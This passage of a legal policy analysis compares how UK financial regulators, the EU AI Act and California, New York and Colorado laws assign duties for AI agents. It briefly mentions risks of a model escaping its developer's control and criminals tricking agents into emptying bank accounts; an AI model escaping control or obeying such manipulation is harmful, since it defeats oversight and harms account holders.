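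The FCA acknowledged that these legal questions can be complex, especially where a language model relies on personalised context. It expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models generate, and to back them with operational safeguards. The safeguards matter more, because an agent can display "this is not financial advice" and still name a lender to the buyer unless a control stops it.

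Authorised firms have to prepare for agents they did not build. A lender that receives the buyer's application has to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the buyer has consented to and what the agent may do for her. In separate consumer guidance, the FCA describes two ways to delegate: approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits.

Albu reports that the FCA is already talking to companies that want to offer personal AI agents to UK consumers. The FCA is directing them to its AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test products. It also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms and policymakers, though Stan notes that the sprint has no date yet.

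### Four regulators and four perimeters

The FCA's statement followed a joint one by the DRCF, whose members are the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and Ofcom. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, covers each regulator's current work on personal AI agents, how existing law applies to them, and how the four regulators will cooperate as more people use these agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) sent ministers, including the Chancellor, a joint letter that also set out what the regulators expect of firms bringing these agents to market.

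A company outside the FCA's perimeter is still subject to consumer protection law if it deals with consumers, and to data protection law if it decides how to use personal data. Even if the FCA could not act, the CMA might be able to if the company's general-purpose assistant misled the buyer about early repayment charges, and the ICO might be able to if the company misused the payslips she had uploaded.

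Those laws are a poor substitute for authorisation, though, because they do not require anyone to examine a mortgage agent before it launches. Mills adds that how well consumer law works may depend on the context, citing a 2025 discussion paper by the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales. The buyer would also lose some of the formal routes to redress that come with regulated advice.

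### Where the Mills Review expects strain

Mills, then an FCA executive director, published his review in July 2026 after receiving 140 written submissions. It places AI systems on a scale of five levels, named after the role left to the human. At level 1 the human is an operator using AI as a tool. The human then becomes a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally, at level 5, an observer who monitors what the AI does within agreed limits. ("Operator" here means the person using the AI, not the firm that offers it.)

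The DRCF has a different five-level scale, with each level named after the AI's role. According to Ashurst, the levels are tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. "Collaborator" is the fourth level on this scale but the second on the other, so a firm that describes its product to a regulator should say which scale it is using.

The table applies Mills's levels to the mortgage agent. The third column gives the probable legal result for a firm that meets the business test, and the last gives Mills's own assessment of how well the perimeter works at each level.

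| Level and human role | What the mortgage agent does | Probable result under the activity test | Mills's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Explains fixed and tracker rates | Outside | Operates effectively |
| 2, collaborator | Compares and ranks current deals with the buyer | Often outside; paid placement or links to lenders may bring it in | Increasing complexity |
| 3, consultant | Recommends one lender's five-year fix | Advising | Emerging pressure point |
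| 4, approver | Completes the application and sends it when she agrees | Arranging | Pressure point |
| 5, observer | Moves her to a cheaper mortgage whenever it finds one | Arranging; perhaps no advice | Potential mismatch |

The perimeter comes under strain earlier than most of the other rules that Mills examined. In his assessment, the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, works effectively up to level 3 and reaches a pressure point only at level 5. The same is true of the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* quotes Matthew Gregory, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, who identified the perimeter and operational resilience as the areas with near-term pressure points. Elsewhere Mills writes that existing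 regulatory levers still work effectively through level 3, which is hard to reconcile with his assessment of the perimeter.

In the mortgage example, the law becomes clearer once the agent acts, although Mills expects the strain to grow with each level. Ranking deals at level 2 can steer a buyer towards a particular lender without anyone carrying on a regulated activity, whereas sending an application at level 4 is arranging on almost any reading. The FCA's November statement fits this pattern because it focuses mainly on the move from information to action, where the FCA's powers are also strongest.

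Mills has a better case if several firms share the work. A general-purpose platform could choose the mortgage while an authorised broker behind it submitted every application. The broker would be arranging, and the platform could describe itself as an introducer even though it had made the choice that mattered. The same dispute arises over who initiates a payment under a standing mandate. At level 3 the uncertainty is mostly about whether anyone is carrying on a regulated activity, while at level 5 it is about which firm is doing so.

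At the highest level, an agent that switches the buyer's mortgage without first recommending the switch to her may not be advising anybody. For investments, this kind of discretion is covered by a separate activity, managing assets. Mortgages have no equivalent, so whether the agent is supervised would depend almost entirely on the definition of arranging.

### Influence from outside the perimeter

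Mills identifies three pressure points, all of which concern firms that shape financial decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity.

General-purpose AI can influence what people buy, but the protections apply only to the regulated part of the process. A homebuyer may choose a lender during an unregulated conversation with an assistant and then apply directly. The lender has to treat her fairly, but nobody has to show that the assistant compared the right mortgages.

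Authorised firms also face rules that their unregulated rivals do not. Under a regime called targeted support, authorised firms with permission can now recommend pension and investment options to groups of customers with similar characteristics. A general-purpose assistant may go further and tailor its answer to one person's salary, debts and plans. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules prevent them from offering similar help. International Adviser reports that the trade body PIMFA welcomed the review partly because it wants regulated firms to be able to compete on equal terms.

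The last pressure point is money, since subscriptions, referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing could make an assistant resemble a broker before regulators adapt. This is probably the most useful of the three for a supervisor. Payments leave records, so it is easy to find out whether a lender paid for a buyer's application, even though the assistant's influence on the buyer is hard to measure.

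Mills's evidence on consumers comes from focus groups and a survey of more than 5,000 UK users of financial services, according to the FCA's summary of the project, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). About 26% trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, and one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them. Demand is strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments. Only about 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice, so a large group who would otherwise have no adviser might use an assistant.

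These figures show that people are willing to rely on AI, but not how often an assistant changes what someone buys or whether the purchase turns out badly. More worryingly, many consumers did not realise they might have little or no formal recourse if something went wrong, and some assumed protections that did not exist. A warning could correct that mistake without changing the perimeter, which may be why the FCA has emphasised disclaimers so heavily.

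Mills nevertheless finds the activity-based foundation "broadly sound", because it captures advising, arranging and promotion whatever technology a firm uses. He also did not observe technology firms trying to enter finance as a core business. But he concludes that influence over consumers increasingly sits outside the perimeter.

These findings are compatible, because an activity test was never meant to capture all influence. Newspapers' money pages and well-informed relatives have always been able, without a licence, to influence which mortgage people choose. AI increases the scale and personalisation of this influence, since one company can hold separate, tailored conversations with millions of people. A technology company can have this effect without entering finance. Its assistant can send buyers to one lender rather than another while the company still earns nearly all its money from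 subscriptions.

The absence of technology firms weakens the case for urgent new legislation, and it makes Mills's concern about unequal competition partly a forecast. But that absence was a finding from July, and by November the FCA was in talks with companies planning personal agents for British consumers. Freshfields reads the review as recommending a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of a framework that remains a strong foundation. That approach seems about right, given evidence of growing reliance and little measured harm.

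### The perimeter review

Mills's first recommendation is that the FCA should examine the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose language models outside the perimeter. The review would look at how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could follow. Lawyers would work out how the business test applies to general-purpose tools, and how the rules on advice, arranging and promotion apply to one continuous conversation. The FCA would then change its guidance, recommend a new perimeter to the government or leave things as they are. (Mills separately proposes new powers over firms outside the perimeter.)

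Mills wanted the review finished within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027 if counted from publication on 6 July 2026. In October, EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that the FCA was folding six of the seven recommendations into existing work. It is unclear whether the perimeter review is one of the six. As of early December, the FCA does not appear to have published the review or announced its start, although its November statement partly serves the same purpose by telling technology companies which activities to check.

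New FCA guidance could clarify when the developer of a general-purpose assistant is in the business of advising on mortgages, and whether the FCA accepts that the publishers' exclusion covers private conversations. Courts would still make the final decision on both. But guidance cannot add an activity to the Order, so if the FCA decided that ranking mortgages for millions of people should need a licence even when nobody recommends, arranges or promotes a mortgage, it would have to ask the Treasury to change the law.

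## How the EU AI Act assigns duties by role

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives firms duties according to their relationship to a product, which is either an AI model or an AI system. This approach comes from product safety law, under which a manufacturer must check a lift or toy against legal requirements before selling it. UK financial law, by contrast, regulates a mortgage broker because of what the broker does.

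No firm needs a licence under the Act. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, firms mostly classify their own systems and assess their own compliance, and an outside body must check a system only in limited circumstances. Authorities can inspect firms, fine them and order a system off the market, but most of this happens after launch.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with recent amendments marked, shows that the Act covers anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU. A model developer in California therefore has duties under the Act once it sells access to its model in France.

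### Three main roles for four layers

A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal non-professional purposes. Importers, distributors and some product manufacturers have roles too. (The Act calls all of these firms operators, but "operator" keeps its narrower sense here.)

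A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that firms can build into many different systems. The Act gives the provider of such a model different duties from the provider of a system. It therefore has three main roles for the four layers of an agent stack, and neither the agent platform nor the integrator has a role of its own.

| Layer | Usual role under the Act | When the role changes |
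|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | It also becomes a system provider if it sells its own agent |
| Agent platform | Supplier of tools or components | It becomes a system provider if it sells a working agent under its own name |
| Integrator | System provider, if it sells the agent under its own name | It is a supplier if it builds the agent to order for another firm's brand |
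| Operator | Deployer | It becomes a system provider if it had the agent developed and launches it under its own name |

Suppose the travel company whose agent books trains to Cardiff starts offering it in Ireland. If the integrator sells the same agent under its own brand to dozens of travel firms, the integrator is the provider and the travel company is a deployer. If the travel company commissioned the agent and launches it under its own name, the travel company is the provider, even if its staff wrote none of the software. The roles differ even if the same people built an identical agent in both cases.

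Either way, the platform may be only a supplier, even though it holds the customer's card details and carries out every step. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift towards this "orchestration layer", because an agent plans and acts across many outside systems, and interactions between agents create new risks there.

The roles can also be hard to apply to simpler software. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation and observes that the line between provider and deployer is rarely clear in practice, since customers adapt systems after delivery and one organisation may be both developer and user.

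### The model and the system

An agent built on another company's model involves two regulated products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies the agent as an AI system and the general-purpose model inside it as a separate object, with its own duties that may fall on a different company. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the same view. Agents are not a special category, but it considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them.

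The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU market or society, the provider must also test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet these duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

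The duties that apply to an AI system depend mainly on its purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment, education and credit scoring. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess the system against the Act's requirements before launch. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

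Other systems have few duties, the main one being to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act also bans certain practices regardless of a system's risk class, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

### Counting operations

The Act and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough measure of a model's importance. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This test is indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech would not qualify, however many operations its training took.

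The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and it notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A model that is unusually good at running agents could therefore face the heavier duties even if it falls below the threshold.

Under the guidelines, a firm that retrains someone else's model becomes a model provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The firm's duties then cover only what it changed. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

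Suppose the travel agent's integrator fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The model has 200 billion parameters, or weights, and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

- Original training: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations.
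- One-third threshold: 1.6 × 10^25 operations.
- Fine-tuning on 100,000 booking conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 10^8 tokens: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 133,000. To reach it, the integrator would need more than 13 trillion tokens of training text, which is more than any travel company has in booking conversations. If the developer did not disclose its compute figures and the integrator had to use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold, the fine-tuning would still fall short by a factor of about 28,000.

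The threshold rises with the amount of computing used to train the original model. A firm that uses 10^23 operations to retrain a small model that took 2 × 10^23 to train becomes a provider. If it uses the same amount on the 200-billion-parameter model, it falls short of the threshold by a factor of 160, although that model is probably more dangerous to alter. The amount of computing is also a poor guide to the effect of a change, since a short fine-tuning run can weaken a model's safeguards. Still, a simple numerical rule spares thousands of small firms from having to work out whether they have become model developers.

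Most of the work of turning a model into an agent does not count towards these thresholds. An integrator that writes instructions, connects a payment tool and removes a confirmation step changes what the agent can do without training the model. The Act's rules on systems cover those changes.

### How another firm becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act moves the provider's duties from one firm to another. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the text as amended in 2026, lists three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

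A firm that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's duties, unless a contract allocates them differently. For example, a lender that rebrands a credit-scoring agent could agree with the integrator that the integrator will keep performing those duties.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it, if the system remains high-risk afterwards. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the underlying model with another developer's could qualify, as could letting an agent reject loan applicants without staff review if the provider had assessed it only for advising staff.

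Finally, a business can become a provider by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. This is the most important route for agents, because a business can often give an agent a new job by typing a paragraph of instructions. If a lender tells its customer-service agent to start scoring loan applicants, the lender probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the code.

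The one-third rule does not determine who is the provider of a high-risk system. An integrator whose fine-tuning uses 1/133,000 of the threshold compute is not a model provider, but it can still be the provider of a high-risk system if the fine-tuning prepares an agent to assess creditworthiness.

The boundaries of all three routes remain vague. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act, is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

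### What the first provider and its suppliers owe

When another firm takes over as provider of a specific AI system, the original provider no longer has that role for the system but must cooperate with the new provider. This duty existed before the 2026 amendments. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that cooperation can include technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

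This gives the lender with the repurposed customer-service agent a legal claim to information that it might not have obtained through negotiation. But the first provider has no duty to cooperate if it "clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The lender would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

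The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

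If the final guidelines keep this approach, they could do much to settle which layer carries the duties. An agent platform that sells a ready-made agent for "any business task" without ruling out recruitment or credit scoring would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and a lender that uses the agent to score applicants could remain a deployer. If the platform rules out those uses in all its materials, a lender that ignores the restriction probably becomes the provider.

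The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This is the only provision that reliably applies to an agent platform with no role of its own under the Act, and it applies only when the finished system is high-risk.

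Free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement requirement, but general-purpose models are not, even under an open-source licence. It is hard to see how a developer that lets anyone download its model could sign an agreement with each lender that builds on it. A supplier that has prohibited high-risk use is also unlikely to sign an agreement about that use, but the exception for clear prohibitions appears in the paragraph on cooperation, not in the one on written agreements.

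The 2026 amendments also allow fines for breaching either duty. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The AI Office may also publish voluntary contract terms. Schnurr, a researcher at CERRE, thinks such terms could help make information-sharing common practice, and that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk.

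### The booking agent and the credit agent

Booking train tickets is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. When the travel company offers its agent in Ireland, the model developer has duties for the model, and the system's provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The Act does not require anyone to test whether the agent understands "next Friday" or to make it show the customer the ticket before payment. A mistake that costs ten thousand customers their train fares would be a matter for consumer law, payment law or the courts.

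An agent that assesses whether people can repay a loan is high-risk because evaluating individuals' creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues contrast it with a finance agent that may use similar software but matches invoices to purchase orders and triggers payments, which does not by itself make it high-risk. The Act has exceptions for systems that do only minor or preparatory work in a listed area, but they do not cover systems that profile individuals, which a credit agent almost certainly does.

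Suppose a Spanish lender wants an agent to score applicants for €5,000 loans by reading their bank statements. Which firm has the provider's duties depends on what the lender buys and what it does next.

| What the lender does | Provider of the high-risk system | What the other firms owe |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an integrator's credit agent as sold | The integrator | The model developer and platform need written agreements with the integrator |
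| Puts its own name on that agent | The lender, unless a contract allocates the duties otherwise | The integrator must cooperate with the lender |
| Lets the agent reject applicants alone, which the integrator had not planned for | Probably the lender | The integrator must cooperate with the lender |
| Tells a customer-service agent to score applicants, and its seller had not clearly prohibited this | Probably the lender, unless the agent already counted as high-risk | The seller must cooperate if the lender becomes the provider |
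| Does the same although the seller had clearly prohibited it | Probably the lender | The seller has no duty to cooperate |

In every version, the lender is also the deployer. It must have staff who oversee the agent and, because the agent is used for credit scoring, must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. A rejected applicant can ask the lender to explain the agent's part in the decision.

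The provider of a credit agent can carry out the conformity assessment itself. Unlike authorisation in financial law, this doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the agent before it scores its first applicant. The lender may well need a licence to lend, but its supervisor grants that licence to the lender, not the agent.

### Private users and agents that call other agents

A customer who asks an agent to book her own holiday is not a deployer, because her use is personal. She has no duties under the Act, while the firms that built and offered the agent keep theirs. If she uses a model developer's assistant directly, there may be no deployer, and any protection has to come from the provider.

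A person can move into a regulated role without changing software. Suppose a carpenter uses a general-purpose assistant to plan her holidays, then asks it to rank applicants for an apprenticeship in her workshop. Ranking applicants is a professional use, and recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if the assistant's developer had not consistently excluded recruitment as a use, the assistant would already be high-risk and she would be only a deployer.

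If the developer's terms exclude recruitment, a person who uses the assistant to rank job applicants might become the provider. She would then have to complete a conformity assessment, with no right to the developer's documentation. It is unclear whether ranking applicants once would count as changing the assistant's purpose or only as misusing it. Making her the provider would put the duties on the person who knows the least about the system, but it would also give her a strong reason to read the terms and rank the applicants herself.

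When one firm's agent calls another's, each is normally a separate system with its own provider, and nobody is the provider of the combination. If the travel company's agent requests a fare from a railway's agent, each company has only the light duties that apply to its own agent.

The position is less clear if the Spanish lender's credit agent asks a data company's agent to judge whether an applicant's income is stable. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines cover interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. The data company's agent could then be part of a high-risk system, even though the company sells only a description of someone's income.

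The data company would also need a written agreement with the credit agent's provider. That is manageable if the provider chose the data company in advance, but an agent that finds its own helpers while it works may use firms its provider has never heard of. A cautious provider would therefore limit its agent to a list of approved companies. The agent would be less flexible, but the provider would know in advance which companies were helping to decide who gets a loan.

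### Which authority is in charge, and from when

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises a system if its provider, or another firm in the same corporate group, also developed the general-purpose model it is built on. A developer therefore cannot move its agent to a national authority's supervision by selling it through a subsidiary.

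Exceptions include AI related to certain regulated products, AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems that financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Its exclusive authority covers a system's deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider.

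| Arrangement | Model | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator's booking agent on another firm's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| Model developer's own booking agent, used by a travel company | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| Bank's own credit agent on another firm's model | AI Office | Usually the national financial supervisor | The same supervisor |
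| Model developer's own credit agent, used by a bank | AI Office | Probably the AI Office | Usually the national financial supervisor |

The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, and order a firm to give access to its system and explain it. It can also impose fines and add daily penalties until the firm complies. A national authority that suspects a breach by a firm the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks, and doubt that it has enough people with expertise in agents.

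The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and most of the transparency rules since August 2026, but the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

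Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A credit agent that an integrator launches in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for some time, as could further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The grace period makes sense for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but an agent may get a new underlying model every few months. The amendments do not settle whether each new model counts as a significant change in design.

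### Criticisms of the role scheme

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act treats AI models and systems as fixed. It assumes that a firm can define them at launch, that their risks then remain fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided among clearly defined roles. But an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions people give it, which often change after launch. If the travel company connected its booking agent to staff email and the company's bank account, the agent could do far more damage, but its use would be no closer to those on the high-risk list.

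The Commission would reply that the existing definitions already cover agents, although it calls its own views on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues add that lawmakers deliberately defined AI systems independently of their architecture, so that they would not have to rewrite the definition for each new design. The code of practice for models with systemic risk also requires developers to test their models inside larger systems with tools, not just with isolated questions.

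These replies show that agents fall within the Act, but not that its duties increase when an agent becomes more dangerous. The code covers how a developer tests its model, not the tools that customers later connect to it. The criticism seems right for the travel company's expanded agent.

The Act's classes are also hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. However, the study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers settled the final text, so it is weak evidence of how well firms can classify agents now.

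Their second objection is what they call the many-hands problem, in which no single firm has all the relevant information. An integrator has to design human oversight for a high-risk agent, but it may know too little about the model to predict how it will fail, and the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough detail. Many agents also rely on tools from firms that are neither model providers nor system providers. After an accident, the evidence may be spread across all these companies, which makes it hard to establish the causal link that triggers a duty to report.

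The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act require a system's original provider to disclose known failures and give access for testing when another firm takes over as provider. They also back the agreements between providers and their suppliers with fines. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts will produce enough information or cooperation. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what firms already report, which would help with risks that no single firm can see. The amendments are too recent to judge how well they work, and they don't cover agents outside the high-risk class.

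Another problem is that the line between a model and a system is unclear, and the Act adds to the confusion by defining a general-purpose AI model without defining an AI model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components they had added around the model had elicited the obscene output.

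The line is usually clear when an integrator uses another company's model over the internet and cannot change it. It is less clear when the integrator adds an adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters that works alongside the original model. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, those parameters would seem to be part of the model. The one-third rule makes this question less important, because training an adapter almost never takes enough computing power to make the integrator a model provider.

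Nannini and colleagues raise what may be the hardest problem, behavioral drift. An agent that stores memories and adjusts to feedback can behave differently after six months even if nobody has changed its software. The Spanish lender's credit agent might gradually become stricter with self-employed applicants because of the cases it remembers. If this drift counts as a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment, and it is unclear whether the change was made by the integrator that designed the memory or the lender whose cases filled it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

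This conclusion covers only untraceable drift. The Act allows a provider to plan for changes in a system that keeps learning, as long as the provider defines them in its original assessment. An integrator could limit what the agent remembers, record each change and compare the agent's decisions on a fixed set of test applications every week. Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A provider that cannot produce this inventory should probably not sell an agent that makes loan decisions.

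## Laws that attach to large developers or to the firm using the system

The AI Act covers model developers, system providers and deployers, while American states have mostly regulated one end of the agent stack. California and New York put duties on the firms that train the largest models. Colorado puts them on firms that use automated systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and on the firms that supply those systems. None of these laws requires a licence. An agent platform that trains no model and makes no decisions about anyone can fall outside both kinds of state law, even if it holds the credentials of millions of people.

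### California's test of compute and revenue

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

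California's threshold is ten times the one at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The 200-billion-parameter model behind the travel agent took 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so its developer would have the heavier European duties, but the model would not create any in California. California's threshold is also about 830,000 times the computing the integrator used for fine-tuning. Even if the original model had exceeded the threshold, the definition appears to count only the computing a firm itself has used, so fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would not make the integrator a frontier developer.

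Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights and deals with the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also send the Office regular summaries of its internal-use assessments, by default every three months.

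The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in civil penalties per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no civil penalty for ignoring their duties to publish and report.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. Booking ten thousand train tickets for the wrong Friday would fall far short of this definition.

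Under SB 53, an agent platform that buys access to other firms' models is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Suppose such a platform stores bank credentials for two million people, and criminals trick its agents into emptying the accounts. If the losses pass $1 billion and the model materially contributed, the model developer may have to report the incident, although most of the evidence is in the platform's logs. If the criminals instead copied the credentials from the platform's database, SB 53 would not cover the incident, and only other laws, such as data breach laws, would apply.

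When a model developer runs its own agent platform, its framework has to cover catastrophic risks from how it uses and deploys its models. Two companies could therefore run much the same agent software, but only the one that also trained a frontier model would have to plan for those risks.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

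New York's law differs from California's mainly in its regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services receives broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so New York's oversight may resemble financial supervision more than California's does. In California, one office collects reports and the attorney general goes to court.

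The Act places its duties on the frontier developer, again the firm that trained the model. A platform running a frontier model in Manhattan therefore has no duties under it either, even though the Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* confirms that the Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

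### Colorado's rules for consequential decisions

Colorado's first AI Act, passed in 2024, never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the original's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

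Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision". A consequential decision is one about a person's access to, or terms for, education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Transport is not on the list, so the bill does not cover an agent that books train tickets.

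Suppose a lender in Denver uses an agent to screen loan applicants. The lender is the deployer, so it must tell applicants about the system in advance and, within 30 days of refusing someone, explain what part the system played. The applicant can then ask the lender to correct inaccurate data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, to have a person with authority to change the decision reconsider it.

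The firm that sold the lender its agent is a developer under the Act, even if it trained no model. It must describe the agent's intended uses, its known limitations and, as far as it knows, the kinds of data used in training. It must also explain how to monitor the agent, and tell the lender about material updates. A change to the default settings can count as a material update if the firm should know that it is likely to affect the results.

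Colorado's definition of a developer also includes a firm that makes a component designed, marketed or configured for use in such a system. An agent platform that sells a loan-screening template, or sets up its software for the lender's credit decisions, could therefore have a developer's duties.

The disclosure duties usually won't apply to a general-purpose platform, because they apply only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for consequential decisions. A component maker is also not a developer if another firm builds the component into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge". This gives the platform a reason not to ask what its customers are building. The legislature could have used the stricter test it applied to updates, which makes a developer responsible for what it "reasonably should know".

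A separate exclusion covers conversational assistants that nobody markets or intends for consequential decisions and whose acceptable-use policies forbid using their output in such decisions.

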